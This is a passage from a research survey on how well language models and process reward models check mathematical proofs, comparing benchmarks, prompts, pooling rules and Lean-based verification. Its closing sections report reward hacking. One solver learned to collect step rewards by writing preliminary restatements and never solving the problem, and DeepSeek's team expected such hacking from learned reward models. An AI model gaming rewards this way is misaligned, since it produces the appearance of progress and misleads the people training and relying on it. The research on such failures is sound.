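GPT-5 flagged the wrong step four times as often as it accepted a flawed proof. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted about as many flawed proofs as gpt-oss-120b, but it flagged the wrong step in half of the flawed proofs and rejected 8 of the 18 sound ones. Its low score comes mostly from flagging the wrong steps. It marked 78% of all erroneous steps as correct, but many of those follow from an earlier error, and its developers had removed such steps from its training data.

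### Asking for a verdict on every step

Identifying the first error from a model's verdicts on every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. The team suspects that having to label each step makes a model inspect it more closely.

Another possible reason is that some models took the direct prompt as a hint that an error exists, because it begins by telling them to identify the first incorrect step and only later allows for there being none. The separate accuracies on flawed and sound solutions suggest this. With the longer task, Gemini 2.5 Pro located slightly fewer errors (51.3% instead of 52.5%) but accepted 81.0% of the sound solutions instead of 52.4%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b improved from 45.3 to 57.8, also mostly by accepting more sound solutions.

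After the prompt change, 12 of the 23 critics improved and 11 got worse. Seed-OSS-36B, for example, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The new prompt makes critics accept more, so it does little for those that already accept too much.

### Longer checks, votes and pooled findings

Longer reasoning improved performance on the task of judging every step. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-120b's balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20b's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 gained about 9 points.

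The team then tried to get the same benefit from many short checks. It had gpt-oss-20b check each solution 32 times at low effort, then simulated majority votes among 4 to 16 of those checks. Voting made almost no difference. The team attributes this to proof checking being sequential work, so several quick checks can't replace a careful one.

Zhou and colleagues, who adjust a critic's strictness through its internal activations, found a similar result when critics named the first error. Voting over eight critiques raised Qwen3-8B's score from 29.1 to 31.2. With voting, the model accepted 92.1% of the correct solutions, up from 78.6%, but located only 18.8% of the errors, up from 18.0%.

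A majority vote, however, is a poor way to combine critics that miss most errors. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of flagging a wrong step. A majority of nine independent checks will flag it only 10% of the time, but at least one of the nine will flag it 96% of the time. Counting every flag also produces more false alarms.

Wang and colleagues at Amazon tested both rules on *Hard2Verify* in 2026. In their *Reasoning Jury*, several models independently list the defects they find. The researchers combined the lists by majority vote, by taking every flagged step (the union), or through a discussion led by a moderator model that sees neither the problem nor the proof. The scores are balanced F1 over all steps.

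| Jury | Best single model | Majority vote | Union | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Three runs of Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Five small or medium open models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Five strong models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |

Majority voting lowered the score in every row, but the union added 10 to 14 points for every jury without GPT-5.4. Parallel checks can therefore help a lot if the rule for combining them suits the critics' weakness. The discussion added at most 3 points to the union, which is within the margin of error, so most of the benefit came from pooling. The pooled checks didn't need to come from different models, since three runs of gpt-oss-120b did as well as five different open models.

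The discussion among three runs of gpt-oss-120b cost $12.35 for the whole benchmark. Having Claude Opus 4.6 check each proof once cost $79.13 and scored 73.7. The discussion used over seven times as many tokens, but each token cost far less.

False alarms remain the weakness of pooling. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reducing them. A language model rewrites the proof as blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each block separately, and a final call matches the errors to the original steps. When every flag from eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini was counted, reading the whole proof and checking it in blocks both caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but checking in blocks produced 28% fewer false flags per proof.

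One IMO proof shows how the blocks help. Early on, the proof shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since S could contain 1 and −2. With the earlier statement written out beside the lemma's argument, the model caught the mismatch.

### Checking one's own proofs

The Salesforce team also compared how the three models that wrote the proofs judged one another's work. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted correct steps more often in their own solutions than in the other models'. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. Both models caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions. Because this was true of GPT-5 as well, Gemini's errors were probably harder to detect in general, and Gemini's failure to catch them need not reflect a bias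 toward its own work. All three models caught the largest share of wrong steps in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions.

The team concluded that checking is easier than solving, because each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This comparison is weak. Let c be the share of steps that are right, a the share of right steps that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong steps that it catches. Then

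share of steps judged correctly = c × a + (1 − c) × b

A verifier that accepts everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so without checking anything it judges a share c of the steps correctly, the same share that the solver got right. If it also caught a few errors, it would score higher than the solver. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct judged about 61% of all the steps correctly, although it caught only a tenth of the wrong ones. The three frontier models had written only 58% of the steps correctly, but this doesn't show that Llama checks proofs better than they write them.

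Whole solutions give a better comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a sound proof in 6% of its attempts. As a verifier, it gave the correct first-error label, counting −1 for sound proofs, to 37.5% of the 200 solutions. Always answering −1 would have scored 21%. These results partly support the team's conclusion, although the solutions it checked include those by the two stronger models. Naik and colleagues also found that small open models can come within about 10 points of frontier models at judging proofs. But critics that are better at solving problems generally did better on *Hard2Verify*, and its team suggests that a verifier may need some solving ability.

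### Models of 2026 and the lead over PRMs

The *Hard2Verify* scores published for the frontier models of 2026 measure how well they judge every step, which is easier for a strong critic than naming the first error. For most of these scores, Wang and colleagues used their own prompt, which tells the model to report only defects it can describe specifically.

| Verifier | Prompt | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1 over steps |
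|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 78.7% | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Original | – | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Amazon | 82.8% | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original | 78.6% | 83.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Original | 61.7% | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Amazon | 62.5% | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Amazon | 56.5% | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Amazon | 51.6% | 66.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Amazon | 50.3% | 65.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | None | 48.4% | 60.3 |
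| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | None | 22.1% | 35.5 |

The results don't show that Gemini got worse between versions, because the prompt also affects scores. gpt-oss-120b scored 9 points lower with the Amazon prompt, which discourages vague objections and probably some justified ones too. Even so, over-acceptance has not disappeared, since Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the wrong steps. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 with the original prompt, possibly because many of the remaining disagreements concern debatable labels.

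In Wang and colleagues' *FaithSieve* tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro located errors in olympiad proofs with 71 to 72% exact accuracy. GPT-4o wrote those proofs, so the results don't show how well the models would find errors in a frontier model's proofs.

The strongest reasoning models have widened their lead over PRMs. On ProcessBench, the best critic in the 2026 comparison was 6 points ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 was 32 points ahead of the same PRM at naming the first error, and the open gpt-oss-120b was 23 points ahead. Not every reasoning model beat the PRM, as Qwen3-14B tied with it at 37.3, and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored below it. The advantage also varies by task. At judging every step, Universal-PRM-7B nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4, with 60.3 against 60.4.

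These PRMs date from 2024 and 2025, and all give a score without written reasoning. A trained verifier that also reasons in writing does better. Zhou and colleagues tested FARE-20B, which was trained from gpt-oss-20b on 2.5 million examples. It scored 41.5 at naming the first error, compared with 31.4 for gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort. Adjusting its activations to make it stricter or more lenient raised its score to 51.1. But without this training, gpt-oss-20b had scored 45.3 at high effort, and 57.8 when it judged every step. On these proofs, more reasoning and a better prompt improved gpt-oss-20b at least as much as training it to be a verifier.

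## University and research proofs, and formal checking

Olympiad proofs are hard to check, but they mostly use elementary mathematics. University and research proofs also depend on advanced theorems, whose conditions are easy to overlook. The tests at this level are recent, and those on research proofs are very small. Some of these tests combine a language model with Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every inference.

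### VerifierBench

VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) that tests verifiers, contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. The problems come from course exams, qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics located and explained the errors in each proof.

Each verifier gets two scores. The rough score depends only on whether it accepted or rejected each proof. For the stricter score, gpt-oss-120b compares the verifier's objections with the experts' analysis and gives partial credit. Rejecting a flawed proof scores 1 if the verifier found every error that matters, 0.75 if it found the main one but was otherwise incomplete, and 0.5 if its objections were mostly wrong. Accepting a flawed proof scores 0.

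| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Credit on flawed proofs | Rough F1 | Stricter F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

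DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 are effectively tied. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the sound proofs (93.8% under the stricter scoring) but also more than 60% of the flawed ones. Across all 11 models, balanced F1 fell by 9 points on average when the models also had to correctly identify where the error was and why it was wrong.

That drop understates the problem, because a rejection for the wrong reason still earns half credit. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.75 per rejection (55.1/73.3), so as many as half of its rejections could have missed the main error. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few proofs but averaged 0.92 per rejection, so its reasons were usually good.

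The scores also don't measure how well these models would do on typical university proofs. The team had one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate proof several times, and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. This removed proofs that were obviously right or wrong.

For 31 of the doctoral-level problems, the team compared how well models proved theorems with how well they checked proofs. Models that were better at proving theorems rejected more of the flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the sound ones (−0.49), so proving ability was only weakly related to the overall checking score (0.21). With 11 models, only the 0.78 correlation is clearly more than chance. GPT-5.5 proved the most theorems, 62.1%, but accepted only 53.3% of the sound proofs of these problems.

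The team also trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B as a verifier, using about 2,000 expert annotations and rewarding it for correct reasons as well as correct verdicts. On 94 held-out proofs, it reached a rough F1 of 79.1 with one check and 82.1 when a proof had to pass all eight checks. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6. The comparison may favor the trained verifier because its prompt normally includes a reference solution, but it suggests that training on expert labels can still help at this level.

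### Fatal and recoverable errors

*AdvancedMathBench* objects to ProcessBench's practice of labelling only the first error, because the earliest slip in a proof may be trivial and the error that invalidates it may come later. Its experts mark the first fatal error, which stops the proof from establishing its conclusion, and any recoverable errors before it, which a small correction would fix.

One of the proofs, written by a model, is meant to show that the circle is the shortest closed curve enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions for curvature, which is easy to fix. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is shortest because any shortest curve would have to be a circle, without showing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because every whole number greater than 1 has a larger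 square, so only 1 could be the largest.

If the label were the first error, it would be step 5. A verifier that found only the sign error would then get full credit, while one that found the missing existence argument would get none.

Defenders of the simpler label can reply that this depends on what counts as an error. In *FaithSieve*, Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the earliest step that introduces "a material proof break", so the label in the example would be step 9. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses a similar rule in its prompt for auditing proofs of conjectures. The auditor must identify the earliest decisive failure, explain why later steps don't repair it, and list minor details separately. According to *LeanPRM*, even ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only when it affects the solution's validity.

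A single label is also easier to agree on. ProcessBench's experts often disagreed even about that label, and asking how serious each error is gives annotators something else to disagree about. But a material-error rule still requires some judgment of seriousness, because annotators have to decide which slips to ignore.

VerifierBench still counts a proof with only recoverable errors as incorrect, so a verifier that sensibly accepts a proof with a notation slip is scored as wrong. The team doesn't report how many proofs have only recoverable errors. Some of the apparent over-acceptance may therefore be reasonable tolerance of small defects.

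### Translating doubtful steps into Lean

A Lean proof can settle whether a statement is true, but it may not show whether a written proof of that statement is sound. If the written proof derives b from a and then c from b, a Lean proof that a implies c can bypass a mistake in those steps. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) makes the related point that the manuscripts and formal certificates for OpenAI's published results address different questions.

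FaithSieve, which Wang and colleagues released in August 2026, uses Lean to check individual inferences:

1. A language model splits each step into single inferences without correcting anything, and records the assumptions and the goal at each point.
2. It rates how suspicious each inference looks, from 0 to 1. The system selects the earliest one above 0.6, along with a few before it.
3. The model writes out what each selected inference has to establish, such as that x = 3 follows from x² = 3x.
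4. It translates this into a Lean statement. A separate check compares the two meanings and sends the statement back for revision if they differ.
5. The model tries to prove the statement in Lean, or to refute it if the inference looked wrong. Running out of time counts as inconclusive.
6. The system reports the earliest original step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the model makes a final judgment from all the evidence.

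The fourth stage matters because a small change in meaning can hide an error. If the translation of the step from x² = 3x to x = 3 adds the assumption that x isn't 0, a false inference becomes a true statement, and Lean will accept a proof of it. FaithSieve scores each translation by

S = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol

where S_prem and S_conc measure how well the Lean statement preserves the original assumptions and conclusions, and S_hol rates the statement as a whole, including the direction of the implication. Dropping one of four assumptions lowers S_prem to 0.75 and, if everything else is perfect, S to 0.87. An added assumption need not lower S_prem or S_conc, because both cover only the parts of the original, so S_hol has to catch it.

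In practice, the check often fails. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 that did not match the original claim. The check had accepted 13 of those 20, as well as 105 of the 115 faithful ones. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes a system prompt that describes statements that compile but mean the wrong thing as the top failure in this kind of translation. The prompt instructs the model to leave a faithful statement unproved rather than weaken it.

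When the translation is faithful, the result can be decisive. One solution had derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. The Lean proof shows that this is false. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. (The paper's own explanation says 30a = 24 and a = 4/5, a slip that doesn't affect the Lean proof, which only rules out 4/3.)

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on two sets of proofs written by GPT-4o: their olympiad proofs and a second set for university problems. The table gives exact accuracy (the share of proofs labelled correctly) and three measures calculated from the team's counts of each kind of mistake.

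| Proofs | Method | Exact accuracy | Errors located | Sound proofs accepted | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad (350) | GPT-5.4 alone | 72.3 | 67.5 | 78.4 | 72.6 |
| Olympiad (350) | FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | 81.4 | 74.1 | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| University (200) | GPT-5.4 alone | 75.0 | 60.0 | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| University (200) | FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 | 84.5 | 68.6 | 93.1 | 79.0 |

On the olympiad proofs, FaithSieve made 32 fewer mistakes than the other method. It raised 19 fewer false alarms on sound proofs and placed 13 fewer errors at the wrong step. Both methods accepted 8 of the 197 flawed proofs.

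Lean accounts for much of the gain with GPT-5.4, since splitting and reviewing the proof without formal evidence reached only 73.4% on the olympiad set. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, splitting and review alone raised accuracy from 53.7% to 71.1%, and adding formal evidence raised it to 74.0%. Loosening the check on meaning lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy to 70.9%, slightly worse than with no help.

The baseline is weak, however. GPT-5.4 alone could give only a verdict, within 64 tokens, while FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as GPT-5.4 alone. Taking five votes, or adding two critics and an adjudicator, raised GPT-5.4 only to 76.0% on the university proofs. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B on BIG-Bench Mistake, Wang and colleagues spent about as many tokens on votes and structured reviews as on FaithSieve, and these still fell short of it, but they had turned off the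 model's thinking mode. None of these comparisons clearly shows how well the same model would do with one long chain of thought.

Exact accuracy can also mislead on the university set, where 130 of the 200 proofs are sound. Accepting every proof would score 65.0%, more than the small critic Qwen3.5-9B alone (61.0%) or Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (47.5%). By that measure, neither model was useful for judging these proofs.

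FaithSieve's results ranged from 60% in convex analysis to 100% in linear algebra, but each subject had only 20 to 50 proofs. Lean is most useful where its library already has the necessary definitions and theorems.

### When Lean rejects a correct step

FaithSieve treats a failed Lean proof as inconclusive, but training labels must be definite. For *LeanPRM* (October 2026), a model wrote each step of a proof in ordinary language alongside a matching step in Lean, without seeing Lean's response. The first step to fail in Lean and every later step were labeled "incorrect". A second model tried to identify failures caused only by the formal language. This produced 152,000 step labels without human annotators.

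Many of the failures were not mathematical errors. Before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 read 47 proofs labelled incorrect and found no error in 20 of them. In the worst categories, which covered failures such as rewriting an equation in the wrong direction, it judged 28 of 30 flagged steps sound. The researchers removed those categories, but the model still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two largest categories that remained. A large minority of the "incorrect" labels may therefore mark correct mathematics.

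The labels were still useful for training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on either the Lean labels or the human labels from PRM800K to reason about a proof and then label its steps. They also tested newer commercial models with the same instructions. For *Hard2Verify*, the table gives balanced accuracy on whole proofs, not on locating the first error.

| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 | *Hard2Verify*, whole proofs | Every step labelled correctly, LeanPRM-Bench |
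|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 75.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, PRM800K labels | 83.0 | 63.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 37.1 | 48.2 |

Trained on human labels, the 4B model came within 2 points of the Claude models on ProcessBench but was about 18 to 23 points behind them on Hard2Verify, so judging by ProcessBench alone would make it look about as good as a frontier model. Training on Lean labels helped more on proofs and almost not at all on ProcessBench. Training seems to help most on material similar to the training data.

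The last column is harder to interpret, because LeanPRM-Bench takes its labels from Lean too. All four commercial models gave answers that differed from the labels on the same 26 of its 200 proofs. Some of those proofs may be very hard to judge, and others may have the wrong label.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) avoids some of these problems by involving the author. It uses Lean to point out gaps in a research paper, and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading or a repair would change a main result.

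### Small tests on research proofs

Much research mathematics is still hard to express in Lean. Pseudo-formalization, in which a model rewrites a proof as separate blocks in ordinary language, is meant for such cases. Barkallah and colleagues tested it on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, it found more of the known errors than reading the whole paper did, but both methods missed roughly 40%.

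Their second research test, FirstProofGradingBench, comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own work and referee the proofs that AI systems submit. Barkallah and colleagues kept only the 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of these were flawed, with 24 errors between them. A verifier has to locate each error and correctly explain it. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors using pseudo-formalization and 54% by reading the whole proof, with about the same share of false objections.

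The difference is about three errors. A share based on 24 errors has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched it, so the scoring could favor objections phrased the way GPT-5.5 would phrase them.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tests an agent based on GPT-5.4 on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 10 of them flawed. The agent tries to write out each step in full, listing what it takes from the proof and what it takes from outside sources, instead of looking for errors directly. It accepts a proof only if it can justify every step. For a flawed proof, it gets credit only if it rejects the proof and identifies a faulty step.

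| Method | Sound proofs judged correctly (of 11) | Flawed proofs judged correctly (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Step-by-step agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent caught every flawed proof, but it scored no higher overall than reading one sentence at a time. The three sound proofs it rejected all relied on unstated conventions. Two of them divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. Specialists would assume these entries were positive, but the stated conditions allowed them to be 0.

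A verifier that catches ten out of ten flawed proofs could still miss many others. One that accepts a quarter of all flawed proofs would catch ten in a row with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The same caution applies to *TCSAlgBench* (2026), in which an author reviewed ten computer-science proofs that a panel of GPT-5.5 verifiers had accepted and found all ten correct. That review also didn't cover sound proofs the panel may have rejected.

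Results on public problems are also hard to interpret. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when asked simply to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had learned from published discussions of First Proof. The better prompt may also have helped, and the test is too small to separate the two effects.

### Finding an error and judging how much it matters

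A verifier that looks hard for errors will also find trivial or imaginary ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system called OSVerify. A model first searches the whole proof and progressively smaller parts of it for possible errors. It then judges each one separately as not real, minor or substantial, and rejects the proof only if at least one error is substantial.

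The aim is to save experts' time without losing valid proofs. Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, R the share of flawed proofs that the verifier rejects, and F the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. For each valid proof that gets through, an expert has to read on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

proofs. On FirstProof-Eval, a set of research-level proofs, Nie and colleagues limited F to 5%. With gpt-oss-120b, voting then rejected 35.9% of the flawed proofs and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. If one proof in 20 is valid and F is exactly 5%, an expert would read about 14 proofs per valid one after voting and about 9 after OSVerify.

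Working mathematicians have also reported on much newer models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes AI checks of an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error, but OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. In another project, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof after OSVerify found a major error, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

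OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 preprints in a set from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision, so most of these errors were probably recoverable. Individual cases like these show that a frontier model can miss a real error many times in a row, but they can't show how often OSVerify flags correct work as wrong.

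## What the results say about process supervision

The ProcessBench result of 2024, in which a prompted reasoning model found errors better than any PRM, could support three different claims:

- Process supervision fails. Training on whole solutions teaches a model to check steps, so step labels are unnecessary.
- Cheap step labels fail. Most PRMs of the time had learned from Monte Carlo labels, and better labels would have produced better PRMs.
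- One-pass scoring fails. A model that scores each step without writing any reasoning can't match one that writes out a check.

o1-mini differed from the PRMs in training and format, and perhaps in size, so its lead can't show which claim is right. The benchmark also measures only how well a verifier finds errors. It doesn't test whether rewarding a solver for good steps improves the solver, which is the other half of process supervision. A reasoning model that locates errors well could itself supply those rewards.

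### An experiment to separate the claims

A clean test would train a verifier for every combination of label and format, using the same starting model and the same set of solutions. The labels would be final answers, Monte Carlo estimates or human judgments, and the format would be a one-pass score or a written check. If final answers worked as well as human step labels, step labels would be unnecessary. If human labels beat Monte Carlo labels in both formats, the Monte Carlo labels would be limiting the verifiers' accuracy. If written checks beat one-pass scores with every kind of label, one-pass scoring would also be limiting it.

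Each published study covers part of this grid. The Qwen team's comparison supports the claim about cheap labels, because its PRM scored 16 points higher when trained on human labels than on Monte Carlo labels. GenPRM supports the claim about format, since written checks added 15 points to a 7B model trained on the same labels. The two effects are about the same size.

The argument that outcome training is enough rests on reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model rewarded for correct final answers began to check and reconsider its own work without step labels. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 outscored the best discriminative PRM on ProcessBench. This is better evidence than o1-mini, whose training OpenAI has not described in detail. But it compares a very large model with much smaller PRMs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

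### Training on verdicts alone

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea directly with a method called TIPS. The model reads a problem and a solution, reasons in writing, labels each paragraph right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't depend on the paragraph labels. The model checks each solution several times, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely, including their reasoning and paragraph labels. If careful checking leads to better predictions, training should reinforce it.

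The training set had only 3,200 solutions to MATH problems. The table gives ProcessBench scores for verifiers that all started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. AutoPSV and ImplicitPRM are earlier methods for deriving step scores from outcome labels, and their verifiers here were trained on 197,000 solutions.

| Training labels | Format | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Labels without reasoning | 47.5 |
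| None | Written check | 63.8 |
| Outcome (ImplicitPRM) | One-pass score | 41.5 |
| Outcome (AutoPSV) | One-pass score | 45.3 |
| Outcome (TIPS without reasoning) | Labels without reasoning | 48.2 |
| Monte Carlo (SCAN) | One-pass score | 61.7 |
| Outcome (TIPS) | Written check | 77.7 |

Outcome labels were very useful with written reasoning but nearly useless without it, which strongly supports the claim about format. TIPS reached 85.2 when it started from the thinking version of the same model, higher than every PRM Fan and colleagues compared it with but below o1-mini's 87.9.

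The thinking model's gain of 25 points probably overstates how much it learned about finding errors. Before training, it scored 60.3 and did worse on GSM8K (52.1) than on MATH (70.1), the reverse of the usual order. Qwen3-4B scored about 74 in other tests that used a different prompt. Some of the gain may come from learning to follow the instructions, as some of ThinkPRM's did.

However, the trained model does more than compare answers. It scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH. Even if the model accepted every error-free solution, that score would require an error accuracy of at least 66.7, just above the limit of 65.9 for a verifier that only compares answers. Two annotators also reviewed the instruct model's output on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model had correctly located the first error in 47 of them and correctly explained it in 38 of those 47.

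"Outcome training" can mean rewarding a model for solving problems or for judging solutions, and only the second helped here. As a control, Fan and colleagues rewarded the instruct model for solving problems correctly, and its ProcessBench score went from 63.8 to 62.8. TIPS, by contrast, raised that score by 14 points without making the model a better solver. The control used one small model that had already had a lot of training, so the much larger training runs behind reasoning models may still have taught them to check.

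Fan and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model has worked out before it starts writing. H measures uncertainty in bits, and e is the model's error rate on outcomes. Then the information that the reasoning contains about the steps is at least

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(e) − H(D | Y, R)

The bound is high when the outcome is hard to guess at first, the model predicts it well, and the step labels nearly determine it. ProcessBench's counts show how much the last condition matters. Suppose the model starts with no hint about the outcome and then predicts it perfectly, and Y records only whether a solution contains an error. The bound is then about 0.9 bits on GSM8K but only 0.3 on Omni-MATH, where many flawed solutions reach the right answer.

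Even a full bit doesn't guarantee that the model can locate an error, because it only indicates whether the solution is flawed, and a model can learn to predict that by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to have done something like this. Its outcome predictions improved quickly during training, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version that had first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. TIPS apparently needs a starting model that already has a habit of checking steps, and strengthens that habit.

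The gains were also smaller on tasks where AI agents use tools, between 2.5 and 5.4 points on average. An agent can fail by never taking a necessary action, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

### What step labels still add

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, reach a more favorable conclusion about step labels. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that it breaks a valid argument, and β, that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the argument is valid after step t is then

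pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ

Suppose the cosine solution has a 0.96 probability of being valid before step 2, which contains the false identity. If the PRM assigns step 2 a break probability of 0.7 and a repair probability of 0.05, the probability of validity falls to 0.96 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.05 ≈ 0.29. Because each step's probability of validity depends on the previous step's, an outcome label on the last step also trains the estimates for earlier steps.

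The team trained Qwen3-4B on a fifth of PRM800K, mixed with three times as many solutions that had only outcome labels. They then removed each kind of label in turn. In the table, beam search builds solutions step by step and keeps the partial solutions that the PRM scores highest. The last column gives the accuracy of a solver trained using the PRM.

| Labels | ProcessBench | Best-of-N | Beam search | Trained solver |
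|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.4 |
| Steps only | 58.3 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Outcomes only | 56.2 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

Gan and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are good for choosing among solutions, while step labels remain important for judging individual steps. Removing the step labels did cause the largest drop on ProcessBench. But the version trained only on step labels and the one trained only on outcome labels differ there by just 2.1 points, which could be chance, and the step-label version was trained on far fewer solutions. The safer conclusion is that the two kinds of label carry different information and work best together.

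This result doesn't contradict TIPS, because Gan and colleagues' PRM scores steps in one pass. The PRM's best score is 12 points below the TIPS instruct model's, which had no step labels. Step labels may be more useful to a verifier that can't reason in writing.

The claim that process supervision fails is the weakest of the three. TIPS shows that a verifier can do well on ProcessBench without step labels, but not that step labels would add nothing. In *LeanPRM*, Qwen3-4B learned to write checks from human step labels and scored 83.0, between the two TIPS scores. Those models started from different versions and learned from different data, so a direct comparison is still missing. TIPS also needs solutions with known final answers, which proofs don't have.

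### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

A good verifier doesn't necessarily provide a good reward for training a solver. Guo and colleagues tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1 and abandoned them for three reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. It was also hard to judge whether a step was correct, since automatic labels might be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, they expected any learned PRM to lead to reward hacking, in which the solver finds ways to score well without solving the problem. Retraining the PRM to prevent this would use more computation and complicate training.

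They still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and warned that their failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work. They published no figures for the attempt, so their account is evidence about the drawbacks of PRMs in one large training run, but provides little evidence about how well a verifier that reasons in writing would have done.

### How a solver exploits step rewards

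In a best-of-N test, a PRM scores solutions from a fixed solver. In reinforcement learning, the solver changes in response to the scores, so it can start producing solutions that trigger scoring mistakes the PRM rarely made on ordinary solutions.

The simplest way to reward steps is to add up their scores. Suppose three opening steps that restate the problem score 0.9 each, and three attempts at solving it score −0.5 each. A solver that stops after the opening gets a total reward of 2.7, while one that continues gets only 1.2. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this behavior in *Stop Summation*, where the solver learned to write preliminary thoughts and never solve the problem.

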